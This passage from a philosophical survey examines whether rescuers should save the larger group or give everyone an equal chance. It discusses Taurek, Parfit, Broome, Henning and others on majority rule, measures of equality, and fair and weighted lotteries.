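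The southerners might also accept that they each have a vote and still not feel that they have equal shares in the ship, since they would lose every time and would know this before they paid. Henning shows that the northerners could outvote them without denying anyone an equal say. But Taurek objected that the southerners' equal payments did not give them an equal chance of rescue, and an equal say does not give them one either.

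## Does equal concern for each person favour the coin or the larger group?

The southerners doubt that a policy of always saving the larger group shows equal concern for them, and Taurek ends his essay with the same doubt. Parfit, by contrast, ends his reply by claiming that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." The maxim goes back to the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham's dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Bioethicists have since quoted Parfit's version when discussing who should get scarce treatment in a pandemic.

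Parfit also had an answer for people in the southerners' position. Suppose the five invest in a rescue service and tell David to pay his share, although the rescuer will always save them first. Parfit agrees that this would be unfair, but he does not think a coin toss would make it fair. If David stood to lose only his umbrella, charging him for a service that always put the five lives first would still be unfair, yet nobody would toss a coin between five lives and an umbrella. Parfit's solution is for the five to pay David's share. He and Taurek are closer here than they sound, since Taurek had already listed a lower premium among the things that southerners might hold out for.

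But this only settles who should pay for the ship, not where it should go when the people in danger have paid nothing, like Taurek's poorer neighbours on the second island. In that case, each man asserts without argument that his own policy is the one that treats people equally.

### Majorities and vetoes

In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz argues that tossing a coin and saving the larger group both treat people equally, so equality favours neither. The argument uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. As in Henning's argument, we treat the people in danger as voters who each want the rescuer to come to them. Majority rule then gives the same results as saving the larger group, as long as everyone stands to lose the same amount and the rescuer has no special ties.

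Majority rule satisfies anonymity, which means that the result stays the same when people swap places. If Al wants a holiday in the Alps while Bob and Cait want the beach, the beach wins, and it would still win if Al and Bob exchanged preferences. A rule that always followed Al's wishes would fail this test. So would a policy of giving priority to people with high IQs, which Taurek compares with saving the larger group. If a person with a high IQ and a person with a low IQ swapped places, the ship would go somewhere else. A captain who sails to the larger group would not change course, so Taurek's comparison does not show that saving the larger group treats anyone as less than equal.

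Muñoz considers the objection, from political theory, that people in a permanent majority get their way so regularly that each of them arguably has more power than someone in the minority. Muñoz doubts this way of measuring power, and adds that one-off rescues do not have permanent majorities. That is true of the drug case, so the objection has no force against saving the five instead of David. But Taurek's southerners are a permanent minority, because the islanders choose their policy in advance and everyone's home fixes which side they will be on. The objection therefore keeps some force when people with settled homes buy a ship together.

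Taurek's own view resembles *unanimity rule*, under which a group prefers one option to another only if every voter does. When the voters disagree, the group prefers neither option, and the rescuer may choose either. One person on the small island can therefore prevent a duty to go to the large one. Since it doesn't matter who that person is, unanimity rule satisfies anonymity too.

Even a rule that ignored everyone would pass the test of anonymity, since swapping people who don't count changes nothing. But Taurek does not ignore people. If everyone in danger is on one island, he thinks the rescuer should go there. If we put one stranger on the other island, he thinks the rescuer may go to either. Anyone's presence there would have the same effect.

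Parfit's step from "each counts for one" to "more count for more" therefore needs another premise, which majority rule satisfies and unanimity rule does not. Muñoz identifies it as *responsiveness*, the condition in May's theorem that a single voter can break a tie. In a rescue with one person on each of two rocks, it means that the rescuer must go to whichever rock a third person joins. Kamm and Scanlon's balancing argument depends on the same premise.

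Kamm thinks this is part of treating people equally. She can ask only that each person be able to break a tie, because an additional person often makes no difference to the choice, even for someone who saves the greater number, as Doggett's example of D joining B and C showed.

Muñoz gives a Taurekian two reasons to refuse this. One is that plenty of rules treat voters equally without being responsive. May himself used "equality" as a name for anonymity, and he proved in 1953 that his conditions are independent of one another. Suppose a club acts only when two thirds of its members agree. If three of five members prefer Y and two prefer X, there is a tie. One member moving from Y to X doesn't break it, though two would. Few people would say that this club gives some members more of a say than others. (A moderate follower of Taurek, who counts numbers only when the difference is large, has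 a rule much like the club's.)

The other reason is that unanimity rule makes it easier to create a tie, because any single voter can turn a defeat into one, whereas majority rule makes it easier to break a tie. Muñoz asks why equality should require the power to break ties rather than the power to make them. In politics we often object to vetoes because they protect the status quo, but that objection matters less here, since a veto on the small island only leaves the rescuer free to choose.

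This seems right about equality. C may still have a good complaint if her arrival on B's rock makes no difference to where the rescuer must go. But she cannot say that the rescuer treats her as less than A or B, because it would also have made no difference if either of them had arrived in her place.

### Equal but not interchangeable

Hirose's proof also relies on anonymity, but Muñoz points out that Hirose uses the word in a stronger sense. The proof requires saving A and saving B to be exactly as good as each other, so that whatever is better than one is also better than the other. A verdict's staying the same when people exchange preferences does not guarantee this.

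Taurek can hold that nobody counts for more than anyone else and still deny this. He can say that A's survival and B's survival, like the coffee and the tea, are *on a par*, the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for things that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Your arm and my arm may matter equally, but losing yours is bad for you and losing mine is bad for me, so replacing one loss with the other is a trade-off rather than a swap of equivalents.

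Some of Taurek's best-known critics hold similar views. Muñoz cites a later book in which Parfit says that there are only imprecise truths about how strong our reasons are to help one group of strangers rather than another. Kamm writes that calling different people's lives on a par "seems to be a specific denial that moral equals are substitutable". She also points out that saving one person's finger is on a par with saving another's, but saving a third person's life is better than either. So parity alone cannot justify a coin toss between one person and a million.

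### Which rescue comes closest to an equal division?

In *The Numbers Problem* (2006), Nien-Hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argue from the fair division of goods. They imagine an officer with one soldier under fire in one outpost and five in another. The officer can get armour to only one outpost, and any soldier without it will die. They argue that each soldier should get armour if the officer can reach everybody, and that otherwise the officer should come as close as possible to an equal division, which means arming the five. They add that choosing one soldier over five is a worse wrong than choosing four over five, because the gap is larger.

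Arming the five does not obviously come closer to equality than arming the one. The philosopher Larry Temkin measures inequality by comparing every pair of people and adding up the differences. If the one soldier gets armour, he is better off than each of the five, so there are five differences. If the five get armour, each of them is better off than him, so there are also five. If nobody gets armour, there are none.

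Muñoz thinks this objection misses the point, because Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman are relying on a duty to rescue the soldiers equally, not on a neutral idea of equality. This duty already rules out leaving everyone to die and amounts to spreading the armour as widely as possible. But it does not follow from the idea that people matter equally. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing also counts everyone equally, yet does not mind how widely we spread it.

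The duty of equal rescue may also demand too much. Suppose we can either give 100 people half of some benefit each or give 99 of them the full benefit. Muñoz says Taurek would allow us to give everyone half, while the duty seems to require it. We would then give up almost half of the possible benefit to avoid leaving one person out.

A recent version of the argument uses the *Gini coefficient*, economists' measure of income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and it approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. We can apply it to rescue by treating survival as the good that people receive. If we save the one, that person has all of the good and the other five have none, so the coefficient is 5/6. If we save the five, each of them has a fifth of the good and one person has none, so the coefficient is 1/6. Saving the five is therefore much closer to equality.

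On this view, fairness depends both on whether people have equal chances and on how equally we end up distributing the good. With 100 people against one, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is about 0.01 if we save the hundred and 0.99 if we save the one, so equality of distribution gives us a strong reason to save the hundred. With 101 against 100, the figures are about 0.498 and 0.502. This difference is so small that equal chances can matter more, and we should toss a coin. Many people would find both verdicts attractive, and a follower of Taurek might hope to accept them without adding one person's loss to another's.

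But the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 5/36 whichever group we save. Defenders of the Gini coefficient can reply that inequality should not change just because everyone's share doubles, and that the variance fails this test. This is a reason to prefer a relative measure like the Gini coefficient, but it doesn't tell us whether to apply the measure to survival or to deaths. If we apply it to deaths, the coefficient is 5/6 when we save the five, because one person bears the whole loss, and 1/6 when we save the one, because five people share the loss. Saving the one is then closer to equality.

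Probably nobody would recommend saving the one for that reason, but the reversal is awkward for an argument meant to persuade Taurek, because he describes the choice in terms of what each person would lose.

Another problem is that when a good is all or nothing, the Gini coefficient is the proportion of people who go without it. If we can save *k* people out of *n*, the coefficient is 1 − *k*/*n*. Choosing the rescue with the lower coefficient therefore means choosing the one in which a smaller proportion of people die. Someone who does not see why the number of deaths should matter has no more reason to care about the proportion.

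We could also measure how far each rescue is from saving all six people. Muñoz suggests that Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman may have a measure like this in mind. We write 1 for each person who gets armour and 0 for each person who does not, and treat the six numbers as the coordinates of a point. The straight-line distance from saving everyone is then √5 if we save the one, and 1 if we save the five.

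| Measure | Save the one | Save the five | Closer to equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences between pairs | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Variance | 5/36 | 5/36 | Neither |
| Gini coefficient of survival | 5/6 | 1/6 | Save the five |
| Gini coefficient of deaths | 1/6 | 5/6 | Save the one |
| Straight-line distance from saving all six | about 2.24 | 1 | Save the five |
| Largest shortfall of any one person | 1 | 1 | Neither |

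If Taurek chose the measure in the last row, which depends only on the largest amount by which anyone misses out, then, as Muñoz notes, saving all five would be no closer to equality than saving one of them and letting the other four die for no reason. Taurek does not believe that. He would do better to deny that a single number can measure closeness to equality, as he would deny that a single number can measure how good each rescue is.

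### Two lives for A, but not one for B

Zhang tries to derive the duty to save the larger group from what a rescuer is prepared to give up for each person. Suppose we decide to spend a certain amount to save A's life if it is ever in danger, but only half as much to save B's, with no relevant difference between them. B can object, on his own behalf, that we do not give his life equal consideration.

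Zhang then applies the same thought to the two rocks, with A on one and B and C on the other:

1. If the rescuer saves A, two other people die. The rescuer treats A's life as important enough to justify this cost.
2. B's life is as important as A's, so it would also be important enough to justify the loss of two other people.
3. Saving B, together with C, costs only one life.
4. So the rescuer has a stronger reason to save B than to save A.

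If the rescuer saves A instead of B and C, B can complain that the rescuer accepted two deaths for A's sake but would not accept one for B's. C can make the same complaint. Each complains only on his own behalf, so the complaints respect the individualist restriction.

The number of deaths still matters, but only as background to each person's complaint. Zhang compares this with a plan to turn the Grand Canyon into a rubbish dump. The canyon's value is not a value to any particular person, but someone who hopes to visit has a personal reason to object that depends on that value. The argument also improves on Scanlon's tie-breaker, which gives a person the same complaint whether they are one of two people or one of a billion. On Zhang's account, the complaint becomes stronger as the group grows, because the rescuer has given up more for A.

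Zhang extends the argument to unequal harms. If we save one person's life when we could have prevented a vast number of people from becoming paralysed, each person left paralysed can say that we gave up an enormous amount for a life and disproportionately little for their legs. Zhang thinks that people with headaches cannot make this complaint. Relieving a headache, on this view, gives us no reason to act when someone's life is at stake, so we have not failed to give any reason equal consideration.

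Zhang's argument assumes that two deaths are a greater loss than one. Zhang acknowledges this and notes that Taurek denies it. Taurek does accept that losing both B and C is worse than losing B alone, but the argument has to compare losing B and C with losing A. That requires putting A in B's place, the same substitution that Taurek can refuse in Hirose's proof. Zhang's argument is therefore much stronger against someone like Scanlon, who can accept that more deaths are worse but does not allow complaints from groups, than against Taurek. Muñoz also thinks that we should not read it as an argument against Taurek.

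After these failures, Muñoz conjectures that no convincing argument from neutral premises will settle whether the numbers should count. Muñoz does not accept Taurek's view, which seems "extreme, bordering on incredible", and allows that a few arguments might yet refute it, including Hare's and Sung's. Tristani's *A new argument for saving the many* is more optimistic, and proposes that a principle of "non-unequal treatment" can justify saving the larger group without any controversial idea of equality. To succeed, Tristani would have to show that, under this principle, Taurek's rescuer treats somebody unequally even though it makes no difference who is on which rock.

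### Who enjoys the equal chances?

Taurek argues that saving the five is not better than saving David, because nobody suffers the sum of the five people's losses. In Lang and Lawlor's terms, there is no "super-subject", a single being who would suffer that sum. They reply that there is also no super-subject who enjoys the equal chances that a coin toss provides. If this does not count against the coin, they argue, it should not count against saving the greater number.

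To test the reply that the coin benefits people one by one, Lang and Lawlor put Catherine on one rock and Jules and Jim on another. A half chance is better than none for both Catherine and Jules, but saving the greater number would give Jules certain rescue, which is better still. Considered separately, each person just wants the highest chance they can get. To explain why Jules should be content with a half, we have to point out that Catherine and Jim have a half as well. Fairness is a relation between people, so we can't see it from any one person's point of view.

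Lang and Lawlor conclude that Taurek faces a dilemma. If he may compare different people's chances to see that they are equal, he may also count how many people will live. If he may not compare them, he loses his reason for tossing the coin. Taurek asks for whom it is better to save more people, and they answer that it is better for the people we save. They recommend that he keep the coin toss and let the numbers matter too.

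Lang and Lawlor support this with a case about promises. You have made six equally important promises to six people, and you can keep either five of them or only the sixth. It seems reasonable to keep the five, and nobody would object that you made them to five different people. The cases differ in that a promise binds you whatever else you have taken on, whereas a person's claim to rescue may depend on who else needs help. Lang and Lawlor accept this but think it makes the example more interesting, because you may still owe something to the sixth person, and that does not weaken your reason to keep the other five promises.

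The case shows that we can care about how many people we help without believing in a super-subject, but not that we must care. Taurek can reply that comparing people is different from adding up their losses, so someone can accept comparisons without agreeing that totals matter. He often compares people himself, as when he says that David's loss is as great as that of any of the five. We can see that Catherine and Jules have equal chances by comparing one person's chance with the other's, but we have to count to see that more people survive on one rock, and Taurek's question was why the count should matter.

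Taurek can also deny that the coin toss must produce something valuable. Lang and Lawlor reconstruct him as holding that it is morally better to equalise the chances, but in his essay the toss is what a person who cares equally about all six is moved to do. We might similarly divide our time evenly between two friends without thinking that even division is good in itself. The dilemma is therefore a greater threat to followers who say that we must toss a coin because it is fair. They need equal chances to matter morally, and their case would be stronger if unfairness had a victim. Catherine is the obvious candidate, since saving the larger group leaves her with no chance, but she has a complaint about this only if a rescuer can owe her a chance of rescue.

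## Is anyone owed a chance of being saved?

Cases with one person on each side can help show whether a rescuer could owe Catherine a chance. Two sailors have fallen overboard and the ship has one buoy, or two patients need a kidney and the hospital has one. Neither person in each pair has a better case than the other, and many people feel that the captain and the hospital ought to draw lots. If that is right, Catherine may have some claim to a chance too. But if the captain may throw the buoy to whichever sailor he happens to look at first, it is hard to see how anyone could owe Catherine a chance when there are two people on the other rock.

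### Diamond's coin

The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive utilitarianism from premises about rational choice. He assumed that each person has coherent preferences among risky prospects. He also assumed that an impartial observer has coherent preferences about what happens to everybody and follows the Pareto principle. He proved that, under these assumptions, the observer must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

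Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that this makes the observer indifferent to fairness. Suppose we can either give some good to A or toss a coin to decide whether A or B gets it. The observer cares equally about A and B, so the outcome has the same value, *v*, whoever gets the good. The coin toss then has an expected value of ½*v* + ½*v* = *v*, the same as giving the good to A. Diamond thought the observer should prefer the toss because it gives B a "fair shake".

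The two options are alike *ex post*, judged by the outcome itself, since either way one person has the good and the other does not. They differ only *ex ante*, judged by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Harsanyi accepted that the observer should be indifferent. Others have tried to keep his premises by describing the outcomes more fully. If "A gets the good after a fair toss" and "A gets the good because we handed it over" are different outcomes, they can have different values, and the calculation no longer applies. But this repair assumes that the toss matters without explaining why.

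Diamond's example is still a problem for defenders of utilitarianism. Bradley and Stefansson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, hold that the judgement in favour of a lottery undermines Harsanyi's argument and others like it, and they examine which attitudes to risk and inequality are consistent with that judgement. (This is Richard Bradley, not the Ben Bradley who devised the Batman case.) The example does not show what complaint B would have if we gave the good to A without a lottery.

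### A chance in place of the good

Broome (1984) argued in *Selecting people randomly* that a utilitarian approach cannot tell us when fairness requires random selection. He developed his own theory, based on claims, there and in "Fairness" (1990). A *claim* is a reason, owed to a particular person, to give that person a good. We may also have reasons that we owe to nobody in particular. If one of the two patients is a surgeon who will save other people, that is a reason to treat her, but we do not owe it to her. Broome holds that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength.

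Fairness in this sense depends only on how we treat people compared with one another. Piller (2017) emphasises in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome thinks we treat people with equal claims perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Throwing the kidney away would therefore be perfectly fair, but it would be wrong, because we have reason to satisfy claims as well as to satisfy them equally. Giving the kidney to one patient is unavoidably somewhat unfair to the other. Broome thinks a lottery reduces this unfairness by giving each patient "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", namely an equal chance of getting the kidney.

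The idea of proportion makes the theory apply beyond exact ties, which Broome thinks never occur in practice when we choose between people. Suppose we could measure the strength of two patients' claims to a kidney and found a ratio of 51 to 49. If we give the kidney straight to the first patient, the second gets nothing despite having a nearly equal claim. Broome thinks that someone with a slightly weaker claim "is entitled to treatment only slightly less good". We can't divide the kidney 51 to 49, but we can hold a lottery that gives the second patient a 49 per cent chance.

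If the claims stood at 99 to 1, giving the kidney outright to the first patient would deprive the second of only a 1 per cent chance, so a lottery would hardly be worth holding. A lottery also risks unfairness, because the person with the weaker claim may win. Broome accepts this and concludes that a lottery is fairer overall when the claims are close.

Broome (1998) says in *Kamm on fairness* that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between five people and one, but that we should save the five without a toss because the good of saving them matters more than fairness. On this view, Catherine can have a complaint even if the rescuer was right to go to the other rock.

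### Breaking a tie

Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defends lotteries between people whose claims are equal. He was responding to a public outcry after Brighton and Hove council, in England, decided to allocate school places by lot. When two children have equal claims to one place, he argues, we should not choose between them by a standard such as ability. If ability strengthens a child's claim, the claims were not equal, and if it doesn't, it is irrelevant. Nor should we auction the place. An auction may be fair when two people find a casket on a beach, but not when richer parents can outbid poorer ones for something both children have a right to. A lottery avoids both problems. Saunders does not value the equal chance as an end in itself. He thinks many people are uneasy about school lotteries because they really want the same education for everyone.

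Saunders uses a case about race to explain why the chance has to be more than hypothetical. Harsanyi asked people to choose social policies as if they had an equal chance of being anybody. If a white child and a black child have equal claims to one school place, a policy of always admitting the white child gives someone choosing this way a 50% chance of the place, as a fair lottery does. Saunders replies that nobody really had an equal chance of being either child. The black child can reasonably reject the policy, in Scanlon's sense, while neither child has a reason to reject a fair lottery.

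He does allow natural events to take the place of a lottery. If manna is falling from the sky and nobody knows where it will land, we may let whoever is nearest keep it. Giving places at a good school to whoever lives nearest is different, because wealthier parents can afford houses nearby. Taurek's permanent southerners could object similarly to a rescue policy that depends on where they live.

If lotteries only break ties, though, Catherine has no case for one unless there is a tie. Her claim is as strong as Jules's or Jim's. If claims add up, hers is weaker than theirs together and there is no tie to break, but if they don't, a lottery may be appropriate. So anyone who uses the tie-breaking view to support a coin toss first has to settle whether claims add up.

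### Three defences of the duty to draw lots

In *From Choice to Chance?* (2015), Henning doubts that we have a duty to hold a lottery even between two people with equal claims. He thinks that a lottery is permissible and often convenient, but that a rescuer may also simply pick one of them.

Henning first considers the idea that a chance is a substitute for the good. Suppose there are several hungry people and one tin of food. We could give everyone a tin opener before deciding who gets the tin, or we could give one person both. If we hand out the openers first, everyone has a reason to want one. But it would be a mean joke to tell those who end up without the tin that at least they got an opener. He thinks chances may be like this. Within a lottery it is better to have a higher chance, but it does not follow that taking part in one is a benefit.

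To test this, he imagines two procedures the rescuer might use. In one, the rescuer holds a fair lottery between A and B. In the other, the rescuer saves the person whose name somebody wrote on a piece of paper earlier, without a lottery. B doesn't know whose name it is and thinks both are equally likely. Henning sees no reason for B to pay anything to get the lottery. Now suppose B thinks the name is slightly more likely to be his than A's. If he wants to live, he should hope that the rescuer uses the paper. But if having a chance in a lottery were valuable in addition to the prospect of survival, that value could outweigh the small difference, and B would then have to prefer the procedure he thinks he is less likely to survive.

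This is a strong objection to Saunders, who says that "the chance of a benefit is itself a benefit". It is weaker against Broome. Piller thinks Henning misreads Broome, because fairness for Broome requires equal treatment, and a chance might help us treat people equally without making them better off. But Broome then needs to explain why equal chances count as equal treatment when equal tin openers do not. One answer is that chances reflect how much weight we gave each person's claim in deciding who gets the good, while the openers play no part in that decision. Henning could reply that a rescuer who picks at random also gives the two claims equal weight, since each claim makes its owner eligible for rescue and neither settles the choice.

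The second defence is that using a lottery as the procedure keeps bad reasons, such as racism, out of the decision. Henning agrees but argues that other methods do so too. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager describe a method in which we roll a 365-sided die to select a day of the year. In Henning's version, we then save the person whose birthday comes next. If A's birthday is a week before B's, A wins on 358 of the 365 days, so their chances are far from equal. Yet if the rescuer does not know the birthdays, prejudice cannot affect the result. Henning thinks picking the person in the brightest shirt can be just as innocent.

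A rescuer who thinks he is picking at random may have a hidden bias. Henning replies that a biased rescuer would also misjudge whether the two people have equal claims, so anyone who distrusts rescuers this much should want lotteries even when claims seem unequal. But a hospital that can't remove bias from its judgements of need still has a reason to remove it from the final choice. This may not give every lone rescuer a duty to toss a coin, but it gives institutions a good reason to do so.

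Henning also suggests that institutions worried about sexism could save women and men alternately. This guarantees a balanced result, whereas a coin might favour men many times in a row. It works in his example because he stipulates that people differ only in sex, but real patients differ in many ways at once. With a fixed order, a doctor who knew whose turn came next could also delay one patient's admission.

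Finally, Henning considers whether consenting to a rescue lottery could change people's claims. If you and I have equal claims to use a car this afternoon and agree to toss a coin for it, the loser no longer has an equal claim. But you may not toss a coin without asking me and then drive off, and a rescuer usually can't ask two people in the sea. We might say that they *ought* to consent. If the reason is that a lottery is fair, we are assuming what we wanted to prove. If the reason is that they fear worse odds without one, they are agreeing under duress, because defenders of a duty to hold a lottery think that a rescuer who saves someone without one wrongs them both.

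People might also consent because they prefer known odds to unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard example, an urn holds a known number of red balls and an unknown mixture of black and yellow ones. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. Richard Bradley argues in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* that one thesis about value can help explain both this pattern and the intuition that we should distribute indivisible goods by lottery. Henning doubts that a rational person must have such preferences. Even if he is wrong, explaining why people like lotteries would not show that a rescuer owes them one.

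Henning admits that he still feels the pull of the duty. He weakens it by asking what we would think of a lifeboat captain who has no coin, straws or wheel of fortune and just picks someone. Few people would blame him for that, or for leaving his coin at home. A defender of the duty could answer that the captain has an excuse, as he would if he had left the only rope at home by an honest mistake. But we would wish he had brought the rope, and it is much less clear that we would wish the same about the coin.

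Someone persuaded by Sung's argument might say that the captain should toss a coin if he has one, just in case the duty exists. When the choice is between two sailors, tossing loses no lives, since one is saved either way. Henning objects that an intuition unsupported by a good argument should not count as serious doubt, and that if we treat the duty as real we may blame people who did nothing wrong. This is more convincing as a reason not to blame people than as a reason not to toss the coin. But with five people on one side and one on the other, tossing saves two fewer people on average than saving the five, so caution no longer clearly favours it. Henning also points out that anyone who follows Taurek but accepts Henning's arguments must allow a rescuer to save the smaller group without a lottery.

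### Claims that are hardly ever equal

Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, examines six arguments for allocating scarce hospital treatment by lottery and concludes that doctors should usually give it directly to the patients with the strongest claims. One of his main reasons is that claims are rarely equal, since patients differ in how badly they need treatment and how much it would help them. Even when doctors can't find a difference, there may still be one.

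He argues that lotteries do not save much trouble either, because somebody must first decide who is eligible and whether to weight the chances. Prejudice can influence those decisions, so a lottery does not eliminate it. A lottery with equal chances also ignores differences between patients that ought to matter.

Fumagalli himself uses the case of claims at 51 to 49 to illustrate Broome's view. He replies that this view assumes, without showing, that the second patient should have a 49 per cent chance. Someone else may think that fairness requires us to satisfy the stronger claim whenever we can identify it. This is the better of his two replies, but it applies equally to his own view. His other reply is that Broome gives no criterion for when two claims are close enough to justify a lottery. That is not a serious problem, because many sensible distinctions lack a sharp boundary. Fumagalli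 also quotes Brad Hooker's remark that it seems completely fair for a very much stronger claim to win, but Broome can agree with that. They disagree about whether a slight difference should leave one person with no chance, and examples with large differences don't help to decide that.

Fumagalli also cites Kirkpatrick and Eastwood, who argue that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights for Broome's lotteries. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, defends Broome against them. Errors of measurement may be a reason to prefer a weighted lottery. Suppose that two claims stand at 51 to 49, but we judge them to be 49 to 51. In a weighted lottery, our mistake changes each person's chance by two percentage points. If we instead give the good to whoever seems to have the stronger claim, the wrong person is certain to get it. Fumagalli could reply that it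 is easier to rank two claims than to measure them exactly. That is true if the claims are far apart, but Broome does not favour a lottery in such cases anyway.

None of this tells us much about strangers on two rocks, because patients' claims usually differ, while the rescuer knows nothing that would make one stranger's claim stronger than another's. Fumagalli does say that we could break even a genuine tie by picking instead of holding a lottery, but he needs Henning's arguments for this.

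### What can we tell the loser?

If we do owe people a chance, does it have to be an objective chance, as Almeida thought in Batman's case, or are equal epistemic probabilities enough? Saunders thinks they are enough. It is fair to call heads or tails after someone has secretly tossed and covered a coin, although the result is already fixed. Even a biased coin will do if nobody knows which way it is biased. Broome disagrees, because he thinks a candidate has a complaint if winning was "never on the cards".

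Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, asks what we could truthfully tell the loser. A good lottery, on his view, lets us say, "You could easily have won." He compares four ways to choose between two people, Y and Z, which all give them equal epistemic probabilities:

| Method | Who wins | Could the loser easily have won? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Whoever the coin favours | Yes, for both |
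| Old university lottery | Whoever drew the lower number for a university place decades ago | Only after living a different life |
| Conception dates | Whichever of them was conceived on an even date | No, for both |
| Y's conception date | Y if conceived on an even date, otherwise Z | Yes for Z, no for Y |

The conception dates fail because a child conceived on another day would almost certainly have come from a different sperm, and so would have been a different person. In the university case, the loser would still have existed, but might have gone to a different city and had other friends and partners. Spiekermann thinks "you could easily have won" sounds hollow when the winner would have been so unlike the person we are talking to. Of the four methods, he calls only the last unfair, because it gives Y a worse reason than Z to accept defeat. The others can be fair and still differ in how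 well they help the loser accept the result.

The same question arises with risks to whole populations. Suppose a vaccine will save a million children from a fatal virus but will kill about a thousand of them. In one version, chance decides after the injection which children die. In another, a thousand children already have genes that make the vaccine fatal, but we have no time to find out who they are. The philosopher Johann Frick sees no important difference. If you had a ticket in a truly random lottery, he says, you would have no good reason to refuse to swap it for a scratch card with the same odds plus a little cash. Spiekermann answers that someone who loses with a scratch card could have chosen a different card, while the children with the fatal genes could not have escaped.

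Frick seems right about what it is rational to want beforehand, for the same reason as Henning in the case of the written name. Spiekermann is concerned with what we can say afterwards, and he notices that this fits rescue cases poorly: "Dead losers do not ask for reasons!" He changes the vaccine example so that the unlucky children survive in constant pain. When the losers drown, the reason can only matter as a sign of respect towards people who will never hear it, which is a weaker ground for preferring one lottery to another.

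His test does help with the islands, though. A castaway whom the currents carried to the smaller island yesterday could easily have ended up on the larger one, and Barnett's die could easily have landed on a different number. Both results were fixed only recently, and the loser would have been much the same person if the result had been different. The covered coin passes the test for the same reason. But someone born and brought up at the southern end of Taurek's island would have had to live a different life to belong to the northern crowd. The test therefore supports Walden's "God's Lottery" for castaways but not for permanent residents.

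### Does the winner have a right to the result?

Gerard Vong uses a case about sailors to test Broome's theory when circumstances change after a draw. A and B fall into the sea, the ship has one buoy, and B wins a fair lottery. Before the captain can throw the buoy, C and D fall in too. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, compares three ways to continue. On Vong's reading of Broome, A has already had a chance and drops out, and the other three draw again at equal odds. Vong himself would ignore the first result and include all four. Le Blevennec adopts Broome's later suggestion, which leaves A out but gives B a half chance in the second draw and C and D a quarter each. The table shows each sailor's overall chance, as calculated before the first draw.

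| Sailor | A drops out, equal odds for the rest | All four draw again | A drops out, B has double odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first method favours whoever fell in last, which is absurd. The other two give everyone the same overall chance, so we can choose between them only by deciding whether B's victory in the first draw should count. Broome objects to Vong that this victory counts for nothing in the second draw. Le Blevennec adds that, on Vong's account, a sailor could win every draw except the last and still drown.

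Vong replies with another example. B wins a defective buoy that will save him but cause him a lot of stress. The captain then finds a good one, throws it to B and gives the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to insist on the buoy he won, so Vong concludes that winning gave him no special claim to it. Le Blevennec thinks B has a claim but no reason to press it. If B had won the good buoy and the captain had given it to A, leaving B with the defective one, B could fairly ask why. This explanation seems better, although it commits Le Blevennec to saying that B has a trivial claim to the buoy he won even if the buoys differ only in colour.

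The weighted method extends to any number of later arrivals. If *n* people have fallen in so far and *k* more join them, the current winner should keep a chance of *n*/(*n* + *k*), and the newcomers should share the rest equally. If a fifth sailor, E, falls in after the second draw, the winner of that draw has a four-fifths chance and E has one fifth. Each of the first four sailors then has an overall chance of 1/4 × 4/5 = 1/5, the same as E's. Someone could still win several draws and lose the last, but each win would now make that less likely.

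Whether B has a claim to the result also depends on why the captain held a lottery. If a chance stands in for the good, A has had his share and has no claim to another chance. If A and B had agreed to be bound by the draw, B would have a right to the buoy against A, as in the case of the car, but not against C and D, who agreed to nothing. If the lottery serves only to keep out bias, a second fair draw would be as impartial as the first, but the captain must still keep to the first result unless something changes that has nothing to do with who won, such as two more sailors falling into the sea. Otherwise, he could go on drawing until his friend won.

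## How should the chances be weighted?

If a rescuer owes Catherine a chance, it might be the half chance that a coin would give her, or a smaller one because two people are on the other rock. Those who favour the smaller chance want a weighted lottery, and must say how large each chance should be and why. According to *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases* (Saunders, 2009), Kavka was among the first to propose that the larger group should simply have a better chance. Frances Kamm and Jens Timmermann later described exact procedures.

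### Drawing a group or drawing a person

Kamm's *procedure of proportional chances* is the usual form of the proportional lottery. It works as follows:

1. Give each person in danger the same baseline chance, which is one divided by the number of people.
2. Pool the baseline chances of the people in each group by adding them together.
3. Draw one group, using these totals as the chances, and save everyone in it.

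Doucet (2013), in *Playing Dice with Morality*, notes that Kamm favours this procedure for some choices, but not for rescues like David's.

Timmermann's individualist lottery draws a person instead of a group. We spin a wheel with one equal sector for each person in danger, then save the winner and everyone we can save along with them. When the groups don't overlap, a group of *k* people out of *n* has a *k*/*n* chance, the same as in a lottery weighted by group size. David therefore has a 1/6 chance and the five have a 5/6 chance under both procedures.

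Timmermann still thinks the two procedures differ philosophically, because Kamm's adds up people's chances and his does not. In the passage that *Save the Five* quotes, he says we need not even count the people on each island. Everyone has the same chance of winning, and the winner's companions benefit from someone else's luck. This should appeal to a numbers sceptic who refuses to add claims together but is uneasy about tossing a coin between one person and a million.

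### Saunders's argument from equal chances

Hirose thinks Kamm is not justified in pooling the baseline chances. Suppose A is on one rock and B and C are on the other. Each person has a baseline chance of one third, but pooling gives B and C a two-thirds chance of survival and leaves A with one third. Without pooling, we should go to A with a probability of one third, to B and C with a probability of one third, and to nobody the rest of the time. That would be a waste. If we share the remaining third equally between the rocks, each gets a chance of one half, as in Taurek's coin toss.

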